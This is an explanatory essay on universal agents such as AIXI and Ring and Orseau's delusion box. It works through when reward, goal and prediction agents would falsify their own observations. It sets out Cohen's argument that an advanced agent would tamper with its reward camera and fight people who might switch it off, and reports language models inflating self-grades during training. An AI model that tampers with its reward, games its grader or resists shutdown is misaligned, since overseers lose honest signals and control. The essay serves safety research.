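# Universal agents with different objectives: reward, knowledge and utility over a learned model

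## Universal agents and the delusion box

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. It starts by assuming only that some computer program could simulate its world. It treats every such program as a hypothesis, discards those that its experience contradicts, and chooses actions by their expected value under the rest. The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an optimal learner for arbitrary unknown environments. AIXI maximizes reward, a number it receives as part of its input.

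The mathematics of universal agents doesn't require the objective to be reward, though. A designer can replace reward and keep the same machinery for learning and planning, producing an agent that pursues a fixed goal, tries to predict its input, or tries to find out what sort of world it is in. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared four such agents and asked what each would do if it could falsify its own observations. Answering that requires exact definitions of the agent and of the falsification.

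### Histories, programs and the prior

At each discrete time step, the agent sends the environment an action a, and the environment sends back an observation o. Both come from finite sets. The history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂… is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and |h| is its length in steps. We write ha for the history h followed by a new action a, and hao for ha followed by the resulting observation o.

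Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine writes to a tape that the other reads, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot inspect. The agent therefore never sees the environment's state and draws all its conclusions about the world from its observations.

An environment is a program q that takes the agent's actions and prints observations. A program is consistent with a history h if it prints exactly the observations in h when given the actions in h. Suppose an agent has pressed a button a hundred times and a light has come on each time. The program "the light comes on at every press" is consistent with that history. So are "the light comes on for the first 150 presses and never again" and infinitely many other programs, and no finite history can narrow them down to one.

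The agent therefore needs a rule for spreading its belief over the candidates. That rule is the prior ρ, which gives each program an initial weight ρ(q). The weight of a history, ρ(h), is the sum of ρ(q) over all programs consistent with h. The agent's prediction for the next observation is that observation's share of the weight still in play:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every observation o′ that might follow. Learning consists entirely of elimination: when an observation arrives, the programs that would have printed something else drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights. Each program is deterministic, which sounds like a severe restriction, but as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out, a noisy environment is just a mixture of deterministic ones. (Some programs also stop printing after a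 while, and the weight they leave behind causes complications of its own.)

Many priors would do. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for the problem of predicting sequences, is

ξ(q) = 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the length of the program in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, and twenty extra bits divide it by about a million. Hutter traces the idea to two old maxims: Epicurus taught that one should discard no hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham that one should favour the simplest. In the example of the light, the second program has to store the number 150 somewhere, so it is longer than the first and gets less weight. It keeps some weight all the same, until the 151st press refutes one of the two. Program length depends on the programming language, and so, to a degree, does everything that the agent believes early on.

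### Utility, horizon and the planning rule

The prior determines what the agent believes. The agent's objective is separate and has two parts, a utility function u and a horizon function w.

The utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard defines utility over histories rather than states of the world because an agent's only information about any outcome is the sequence of actions and observations it has exchanged with the environment, so the history is the most general thing it can evaluate. He justifies the use of numbers with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone's preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant additions to the gambles, then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected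 utility.

Hibbard's example is a police robot that watches a gunman aim at a victim. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine possible outcomes, with values from 0 (both dead) to 1 (both unhurt). For each action, the robot multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. With Hibbard's probabilities, the total is 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot shoots.

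That covers a single decision. An agent that plans over many steps also needs a horizon function w(t, k), which is the weight it gives at step t to utility at step k. One option is a window, with w(t, k) = 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that. Another is steady discounting, with w(t, k) = γ^(k−t) for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, utility ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of utility now.

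Ring and Orseau define the agent's behaviour in terms of ρ, u and w. After a history h, the next step is step t = |h| + 1.

(1) Choose the action a with the highest vₜ(ha).

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Line (1) picks the action with the highest value. Line (2) defines an action's value as the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories that could result, one for each possible next observation. Line (3) defines the value of a history that ends in an observation as its utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action, which is computed with line (2). Expanding this recursion gives a tree that alternates between averaging and maximizing. With a window, the tree ends where the weights reach zero.

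In a two-step example, an agent presses one of two buttons, A or B, at each step. After each press it observes a number, and its utility u(h) is the latest number. Both presses count equally, so w is 1 for steps one and two and 0 afterwards. The prior contains only two programs, q₁ and q₂. Button A always shows 0.4 under both programs, while button B always shows 1 under q₁ and 0 under q₂. Program q₁ is three bits long and q₂ is two bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/4, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3.

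| First press | Number observed | Probability | Best second press | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | A | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | B | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | A | 0.4 |

The agent learns nothing from pressing A first, because both programs predict 0.4. At the second press A is still worth 0.4 and B 1/3, so the agent presses A again and ends with 0.8. Pressing B first eliminates one program. If the number is 1, only q₁ remains and B is certain to give 1 again. If it is 0, only q₂ remains and the agent presses A. The average total is 1/3 × 2.0 + 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.93.

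So the agent presses B, although A has the higher expected utility on the first press alone (0.4 against 0.33). It explores because the information raises its expected utility on the second press, not because the formula includes a curiosity bonus. It would stop exploring once further information no longer did so. The alternation of averaging and maximizing also matters, because it lets the agent adapt the second press to the result of the first. An agent that had to fix both presses in advance could do no better than pressing A twice, for an expected utility of 0.8.

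Changing any one of the three ingredients can reverse the decision. If w is zero after the first step, the agent presses A. If u(h) is 1 whenever the latest number is exactly 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the agent presses A twice for a total of 2, whereas starting with B would yield 1. If the objective is unchanged but q₁ is six bits long, q₁'s share of the belief falls to 1/17, the value of starting with B falls to 0.49, and the agent presses A.

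### AIXI as one setting of the rule

The three lines define AIXI when the ingredients are chosen as follows. Each observation consists of a reward r between 0 and 1 and further information õ, such as a camera image. The utility of a history is its latest reward, u(h) = r. The prior is the universal one, ρ = ξ. Ring and Orseau use a horizon of m steps that moves with the agent, while Hutter uses a fixed lifetime and has the agent maximize the sum of rewards until the end of that lifetime.

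Hutter reaches the same result in two steps. If the agent knew the true environment, μ, the best action would follow from ordinary sequential decision theory, which he stresses is unremarkable. His new step is to replace μ with ξ. He has the environment supply the reward because the humans who communicate with the agent will be part of that environment, and they want to dictate what is good and bad. They do so through the reward, which reaches the agent by the same channel as all its other input.

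None of the other variants changes lines (1) to (3). For a goal-seeking agent, u is 1 at the moment it reaches its goal. For a prediction-seeking agent, u is 1 whenever it has predicted its latest observation correctly. The four agents that Ring and Orseau compare differ only in u and w, so if two of them behave differently in the same environment with the same prior, the difference must come from their objectives.

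No one can build AIXI, because line (2) requires the total weight of all programs that print a given string of observations, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print that string. Hutter classes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure can approach its choices with more computation but may never be able to confirm that it has reached them. He had earlier constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t. Its computation time is proportional to t · 2^l, which is still impractical for any useful l. A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data compression method with a sampled search of the decision tree. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

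Universal agents cannot be built, but Ring and Orseau explain in a footnote that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for studying the limits of computable agents. Ideal agents also narrow down the causes of perverse behavior. When a real system does something perverse, its designers can always suspect poor training or too little computing power. When an ideal agent does, the only remaining explanations are its objective and its prior. However, a result about an ideal agent is not a forecast of what a real system will do, because a limited system may never find the shortcut that an unlimited one would take.

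*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, still uses AIXI as a reference point and places it at the top of the scale of machine intelligence. The report measures intelligence by an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted by the universal prior, which favours simpler tasks. No agent scores higher than AIXI on this measure, although others can earn more in particular environments. Real systems can only approach AIXI's score.

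In the report, Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI has not been the main driver of modern systems, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide plans for an engine. Hutter, Orseau and Shane Legg co-wrote the report, so the assessment comes partly from the theory's founders. One of the shortcomings they list bears directly on tampering. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world. The standard theory treats the world as separate from AIXI, connected to it by a channel, and takes that channel for granted.

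### A channel that the agent can rewrite

Ring and Orseau call the assumption that agents exist outside their environment unrealistic, and they relax it in steps. In the first step, they argue that an agent in the real world will probably have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including the sources of its own input. They model this control with the delusion box.

The box stands between the agent and the rest of the world. What the formulas above treat as a single environment now has two components, an inner environment and the box. The action has two components as well, a = ⟨d, aₑ⟩. The second of them, aₑ, goes to the inner environment, which answers with an observation oₑ. The first, d, is a program that the box runs on this answer before the agent receives anything. What the agent observes is

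o = d(oₑ)

and never oₑ itself. At the start d is the identity function, so that o = oₑ and the box makes no difference. From then on the agent may send a new d at every step. Ring and Orseau assume, for simplicity, that the inner environment has no access to d. It cannot react to the tampering, then, though it does go on reacting to aₑ.

In the two-button example, the possible observations are 0, 0.4 and 1, so d can be any of 27 functions. One of them swaps 0 and 1, and an agent using it could still work out the original observation from the inner environment. Another turns every observation into 1, so the agent's observations no longer carry any information about the inner environment. Where observations have separate parts, as AIXI's do, d can overwrite the reward and pass on the camera image unchanged, so an agent can use the box and still see its surroundings.

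The delusion box leaves the agent's formal setting unchanged. The inner environment and the box together form one program that takes actions as input and outputs observations, so the agent's hypotheses already included this program. The agent does not initially know that its actions have two components. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a delusion box sufficiently probable. The planning rule then evaluates a choice of d by its consequences, like any other action.

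The history, however, now records o instead of oₑ, and the utility function depends only on the history. Since d is part of the action, it is in the history too, so in the formal model a designer could solve this by setting u to zero for every history in which d is not the identity. But in a physical machine no part of the action is labeled d, and tampering is a series of ordinary movements, such as holding a picture in front of a camera. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider it typically very hard to predict which movements will corrupt the agent's sensory data.

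Everitt and Hutter study a special case of such tampering, which has the older name wireheading. An agent wireheads when it gets high reward by seizing the signal that delivers it instead of doing the intended task. In their example, a chess program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it were clever enough, it could alter its sensors so that they always reported a win. They represent the alteration by a function modelled on the one in the delusion box, but theirs changes only the reward, and it belongs to the state of the world that an action brings about, not to the action.

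Larry Niven coined the word in a 1969 science fiction novella for people who run a current into the pleasure centre of the brain. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats trigger an electrode in their own brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts that the rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the discovery began when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the stimulation.

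*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. Reward hacking in general exploits a measure that captures the intended objective badly, whereas wireheading interferes with the measuring itself. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, but that soon finds it can do both by turning in circles. This is not wireheading, because the reward signal is accurate and the designers simply chose the wrong thing to measure. A better reward function may stop the robot from circling, but it does not help with an agent that controls the number it receives.

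The delusion box covers wireheading but is more general, because d can rewrite any observation, not only the reward. An agent that seeks a goal or tries to predict its input has no reward signal to take control of, but it still evaluates histories of its actions and observations, and it may have rewritten those observations itself. Whether it has a reason to rewrite them depends on its objective.

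## Reward, goal and prediction agents choose the delusion box

Ring and Orseau argue that three of their four agents, those that seek reward, a goal, or correct predictions, would use the delusion box to rewrite their own observations. Each agent's choice depends on P(DB), the total probability it assigns to programs that contain a box. For the reward and goal agents, they compare the values of the best plan that uses the box and the best plan that doesn't, and work out how high P(DB) must be for the plan with the box to have the higher value. For the prediction agent, they count the errors it would make.

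### The reward agent

The reward agent, which counts each of the next m steps equally, can program the box to replace its reward with the maximum of 1.

Take the value of a plan to be its average reward per step. If the box exists, an agent that uses it earns 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, the attempt earns 0 at worst. The value of using the box is therefore at least P(DB). An agent that leaves the box alone earns some average reward r̄ if the world contains a box, and at best 1 if it doesn't, so the value of not using the box is at most

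P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P(DB) exceeds this expression. Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step without the delusion box switches to the box by the time P(DB) passes 0.67. An agent that earns 0.9 has less to gain and may not switch until P(DB) reaches 0.91. At r̄ = 1 the threshold is 1, because the box cannot increase the agent's reward.

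Both bounds are stacked against the box. They assume that in a world without one, the attempt earns nothing for the whole window while honest work earns the maximum. Ring and Orseau accordingly claim only that the agent switches "no later than" this point. A cheaper attempt lowers the threshold a great deal. Suppose that one step is enough to find out whether the box works, and that a failed attempt costs the agent that step's reward, after which it goes back to earning r̄. Over a window of 100 steps, trying the box pays if

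100 · P(DB) + 99 · r̄ · (1 − P(DB)) > 100 · r̄

which simplifies to P(DB) > r̄ / (100 − 99r̄).

| Honest reward per step (r̄) | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold if one step settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

An agent earning 0.9 would thus try the box at odds of about one in twelve. Like the agent that pressed the riskier button in the two-button example, it would do so because it could use what it learned for the rest of the window.

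A stricter planner would still use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau mention Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a machine would use the box too, because improvement means higher expected utility, which the box provides.

### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once. Its horizon function, w(t, k) = 2^(t−k), halves the weight of utility with each step of delay, so the agent prefers to reach the goal quickly.

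Ring and Orseau define the goal in terms of observations alone. To get a robot to climb a mountain, for example, a designer would have to specify what the robot's camera shows on the way up and at the summit. The delusion box can produce those pictures while the robot is still at the foot of the mountain.

Let o⁺ be the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and |o⁺| its length. An agent that programs the box to print o⁺ succeeds after |o⁺| steps if the box exists, so this plan is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|). If the honest route takes l actions, it is worth at most 2^(−l). The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

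P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l)

Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal and the honest route takes ten actions. The agent values the box at P(DB)/8 and the honest route at 1/1,024, so it prefers the box when P(DB) exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8%. If the honest route took 20 actions, the threshold would be one in 131,072. The threshold halves with each extra action, so the agent is most easily tempted by the box when its goal is hard to reach, and those are the goals for which someone would most want a capable agent. When the honest route is as short as o⁺, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to choose the box.

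These low numbers come from the horizon function as much as from the goal. An agent that gave equal weight to every step in a long window would gain little by arriving sooner. It would climb if the climb was more likely to succeed than the box was to work.

Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one would use the box constantly. That is too strong for the goal-seeking agent, which needs the box for only |o⁺| steps. After that it has collected all the utility it can ever get, so every action has value zero and the definition breaks the tie alphabetically. The agent may well switch the box off, but it won't go back and climb the mountain.

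### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent counts its correct predictions over the same window that the reward agent uses. It predicts the observation to which its surviving programs give the most weight.

Such a predictor can make only a limited number of errors. It predicts the observation with the most weight, so when it errs, the programs that predicted correctly held at most half of the remaining weight. The other programs are then eliminated, which removes at least half of the weight. The total starts at 1 and can't fall below ρ(q), because the true program q is never eliminated. The predictor can therefore make at most −log₂ ρ(q) errors. Under the universal prior, this number is the length of q in bits, so the predictor can make up to 1,000 errors in a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

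The delusion box lets the agent avoid most of its prediction errors. If the agent programs the box to print 0 at every step, it observes 0 whatever the inner environment does. Every program that contains a box predicts this, so the agent doesn't need to know which of them is true. Once these programs make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent favours predicting 0, which is always correct as long as the box works. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent reaches this point sooner than it could learn its whole world, because the set of all worlds with a box has more weight than the single true world. If that set had a weight of 2^(−20), their argument would allow about 20 errors for discovering the box and another 980 for learning everything else, which an agent that blocks out the inner environment would avoid.

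The count is rough because an error can also eliminate programs that contain a box, which removes some of the set's initial weight. The advantage of the box is temporary. In a deterministic world, a predictor that had made all its errors would be right at every step, so it would gain nothing from a constant feed. But the remaining errors may be spread over a very long time, and the agent counts only the next m steps.

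### Which agents blind themselves

All three agents end up with high utility that no longer depends on the task, but they differ in what they can still observe. The reward agent overwrites only the reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. It can therefore watch for anything that might interrupt its reward. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can alter the agent's program, the reward agent comes to behave like an agent whose only goal is survival.

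The goal-seeking and prediction agents replace what they see with values of their own, which Ring and Orseau find closer to human self-deception. The goal-seeking agent loses sight of the world as a side effect, for a few steps and only in the parts of the observation that its goal mentions. The prediction agent can't avoid losing sight of the world. An observation carries information only if the agent could not already predict it with certainty, so any informative observation risks a wrong prediction and a loss of utility.

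| Agent | What it sends to the box | When it is sure to use the box | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | A reward of 1 | P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄) | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | The observations that satisfy the goal | P(DB) > 2^(\|o⁺\| − l) | Nothing of what the goal mentions, for \|o⁺\| steps |
| Prediction-seeking | Any predictable sequence | Programs with a box hold over half the weight | Nothing |

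Ring and Orseau argue that these agents choose the box because they are interested only in "some inner value", not in the environment itself. Without a box, the environment matters to them because it is their only way to get that value.

### An agent that never learns of the box

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs" because the reasoning is less rigorous. Their results describe what the agent does once P(DB) passes a threshold. The largest gap is that they assume without argument that exploration has raised P(DB) that high.

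The assumption is harmless for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau define such an agent for each objective by replacing the prior in line (2) of the planning rule with the true environment. If that environment contains a delusion box, P(DB) is 1, and a reward agent with r̄ below 1 uses the box immediately. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to converge to the behaviour of these informed agents, but they don't prove it, and AIXI is known to explore too little to guarantee this convergence in general.

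The agent may not learn about the box from ordinary experience either. Any program with a box has a twin that is identical except that it has no box. While the box passes observations through unchanged, the twins print the same output. So as long as the agent never tampers, no observation can rule out one twin without ruling out the other, and their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. Evidence about the agent's own hardware, such as a wiring diagram, might favour other programs that contain a box. Without such evidence, the agent has to tamper at least once, deliberately or by accident, to find out.

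If an agent never discovers the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's conclusion fails for that agent. The reward agent keeps earning reward by doing its task, and the goal-seeking agent keeps pursuing its goal. The prediction agent may not lose much in the long run, because it can settle on a model of the same environment without the box and predict every observation correctly. An observer could wrongly conclude that these agents prefer their tasks to the box, when they simply don't know about it. They still have an incentive to use the box, and a single accidental discovery could lead them to act on it.

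A small simulation shows the same switch from earning rewards as intended to tampering with them. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a browser-based program that runs approximations of AIXI and its relatives in small worlds. In the standard world, the agent walks through a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, loses 1 point per step, and looks for a tile that dispenses 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The wireheading demonstration uses a similar grid with an added tile. Stepping on this tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16.

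At first the agent searches for the dispenser normally. It plans six steps ahead, so once the added tile is within that range, it abandons the search and walks straight to the tile. From then on every action gives the maximum reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stepped on it, so its model of the world must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore builds in the knowledge that Ring and Orseau assume, and it can't show how an agent would acquire it. The large reward also makes the choice easier than in their setting, where honest and tampered reward both have a maximum of 1. An agent standing on the dispenser earns 75 points per step on average, and it would give that up for a chance of about one in a hundred trillion of getting 10^16 points. The demonstration adds the effect of a short horizon. While the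 tile was seven or more steps away, the agent behaved exactly as its designer intended.

### Why a capable agent might look for the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason to expect an advanced agent to discover its reward channel by itself. They conclude that an ideal agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what it is about. If people send the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

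The main example assumes that the problem of choosing what to reward is solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has experienced. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the display, while in the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera's image. An agent that believes the distal model raises its reward by improving the world, but one that believes the proximal model can do so by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

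In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six premises that lead from this example to a catastrophe. He begins with the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. He illustrates this with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. An agent with a fixed routine may be excellent at one game, but it won't do well across the whole series.

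Cohen then assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards counted, a test would be a waste of time. If both are plausible and the agent has a long future, a test that takes little effort is worth making. Cohen doesn't think this assumption must hold for every advanced agent, and says he has designed one for which it fails. He expects it to hold unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

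The next premise is that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. Cohen concedes that some agents do. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves Earth and a computer on it that simulates a chess game, so the program would never test the second. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model takes little extra description.

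One of the hosts suggests teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera a few times during training and marking the resulting rewards as false. Cohen replies that the mark must also reach the agent by some physical route, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward equals what the camera sees while no one presses the button", which is a little longer and still fits all the data. He thinks repeating this kind of fix might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and he would like people to investigate this.

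This is a premise about the agent's prior, and for a universal agent one can estimate how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a failed test loses one step's reward, and that the agent earns 0.9 per step over a window of a million steps. Testing is then worthwhile if the proximal model's probability is above roughly one in 111,000. Under the universal prior, a proximal model falls below that threshold if it is 17 bits (about two typed characters) longer than the distal one. Each doubling of the window requires only one more bit. But the bias must be stronger if a failed test loses less than a full step's reward, and a test that loses nothing is worth making however improbable the proximal model is. Under the distal model, holding up a piece of paper leaves the number on the display unchanged, so the test could lose almost no reward.

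Cohen's fourth premise is that the agent loses little by experimenting, which he considers very likely for an agent with many possible actions. The premise fails for a shortsighted agent, because a test takes up a large part of the future that counts for it. In the technology publication The Decoder, he and Hutter describe what happens if the agent does run the test. It sees the number on the paper and receives a reward equal to that number, so it can no longer believe that reward always matches the display. The test can refute the distal model but not the proximal one, because reward does arrive through the camera.

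The first four premises supply what Ring and Orseau assumed, because an agent that satisfies them looks for its delusion box and finds it. Cohen's last two premises concern the consequences for everyone else. They are that the agent has enough possible actions to gain control over its surroundings, and that a sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents at any winnable game. The agent's goal is to keep a 1 in view of the camera forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person will interfere, so the agent competes with people for all the energy there is.

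The hosts find this last part hard to accept, because an agent capable of taking over the world could surely change a line of its own code much more easily. Cohen answers that this would not work for long. If the agent only sets its reward to the maximum, people notice and switch it off, and it loses the rest of its reward. It would also have to prevent anyone from interfering, so it would still end up struggling with people for control.

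The hosts also ask whether other advanced agents could keep such an agent in check. Cohen thinks the guards would satisfy the same premises, and that a more capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever, which they would have no reason to refuse. He agrees, though, that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed.

Each premise also suggests a way to avoid the conclusion. An agent that counts only the next hour's reward has little time to profit from an experiment. Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models. For any sufficiently new plan, some plausible model predicts low reward, so the agent sticks to what it knows. Another design seals the agent in a room with a human operator, lets it only display text, and makes it count only rewards received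 before the operator opens the door. Cohen thinks this would probably remove the agent's means of taking control, although the agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards.

The argument gives conditions under which an agent would tamper, but it doesn't show that any particular system will, because a designer can break a premise and the comparison between the two models depends on the prior. It does show that accurate reward doesn't prevent tampering. The magic box's reports are true by assumption, and the agent still puts a piece of paper in front of the camera. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more carefully specified reward would have prevented the tampering.

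### Do trained networks pursue reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects to applying conclusions about ideal agents to trained ones. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, if the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner strongly disagrees with the many people who expected very capable trained networks to be reward optimizers.

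His objection is based on what reward does during training. In the methods he considers, which include REINFORCE and PPO, the network produces an action and the training algorithm receives a reward for it. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make that action more likely in similar situations if the reward was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Training might produce a network that is drawn to pizza, or one that habitually walks to the kitchen. If no tampering occurred during training, the algorithm never reinforced it. In a note from September 2023, Turner limits the essay to this family of methods, in which the system learns how to act without learning a model of the world to plan with.

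None of this affects Ring and Orseau's statement about the reward agent. A universal agent has no training phase that could leave it with habits. By definition, it chooses by expected reward alone, so it prefers a plan that sets the reward to 1 over a plan that earns 0.9. Turner's objection concerns which real systems resemble this ideal agent. A system that learns a model of its world and searches for plans with high predicted reward is closer to it than a network trained with REINFORCE, and the note places such systems outside the essay's scope.

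In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen responds to Turner that an agent facing new tasks has to learn what it should be trying to do from some of its observations, such as the score in a new video game. The agent treats these observations as evidence about its goal, whatever they are called, and it can interfere with them. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any human without trying to. Turner would say that a chess program simply wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. Cohen regards these as two descriptions of the same program, but prefers his own because it makes clear how strong a bias the program needs to stay that way.

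The hosts bring up evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually lived, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imaginary situations, including ones with sperm banks, and correct a network's behaviour before any of them occur. This is a good reason to expect the gap between training signal and learned aim to shrink as the methods improve, but it isn't evidence that the gap has closed. Cohen and Turner are also partly discussing different systems, since Turner's note leaves out world models.

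### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) tested a simple form of the question on trained networks. It opens with a lemma about an agent whose reward depends on its observations, while its designers care about the true state of the world. The lemma assumes that one action, a_w, is available in every state and manipulates the observation so that the expected reward is 1. It also assumes that every honest action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is below 1. The agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step.

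An agent that always chooses a_w collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can get. An agent that starts with an honest action gets at most r_task now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is greater than zero, so manipulation is the better choice in every state. If honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.2, however patient or impatient it is.

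The lemma is close to a special case of Ring and Orseau's argument. The lemma's agent knows that manipulation is available, so P(DB) is 1, and their threshold is then met for any r̄ below 1. The lemma has the advantage of a complete proof, but because it assumes this knowledge, it does not address whether an agent would discover the manipulation.

The experiment uses self-grading as the form of manipulation. A language model answers a question and, in two of the three conditions, grades its own answer between 0 and 1. In the Control condition, the model gives no grade and its reward is the true quality of the answer. In the Honest condition, the model gives a grade, but this has no effect on the reward, which is still the true quality. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade is the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same instructions, so any difference between them must come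 from the link between grade and reward.

The researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, served as the true quality of the summaries.

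On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy both came to about 0.20. The researchers measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

| Task | Inflation when the grade is the reward | Inflation when the grade has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.92 | 0.55 |
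| Film reviews | 0.20 | Near zero or negative |

The models overrated their summaries by 0.55 even when the grade did not affect their reward, and by another 0.37 when it did, so most of the inflation occurred without any incentive. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure, since a decent summary can share few words with the reference. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, almost all the inflation appeared only when the grade was the reward.

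Manipulation did not always replace the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right. This is consistent with the lemma, because the model can answer well and claim a perfect score in the same round, whereas the agent in the maze had to give up its search to reach the tile.

The study used one of the training methods that Turner's essay covers, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. REINFORCE strengthens whatever preceded a higher reward than usual. When the grade is the reward, high grades precede high rewards, so the model gives them increasingly often. A habit of writing a high number would produce the same results as a pursuit of reward. To find a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, the researchers would have had to offer the trained models a choice between a reward without the task and the task without a reward. The experiment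 does show that a network can exploit its reward channel without understanding it.

Tampering was also easier for the models than it would be with a delusion box, because the instructions asked them for a grade in every round and they didn't have to discover how to do it. The researchers acknowledge that their models are fairly small and that giving oneself a high grade is a very simple form of tampering. They recommend separating the grade from the reward, which removed the extra inflation in their tests, but they doubt that this will be enough for more capable systems. A model that knew people used its grades to decide whether to deploy it could inflate them to influence that decision, even if the grades never affected its reward.

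## The knowledge-seeking agent in deterministic worlds

The fourth agent that Ring and Orseau compare tries to find out which world it is in. They argue that it has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it learns nothing from observations it chose itself.

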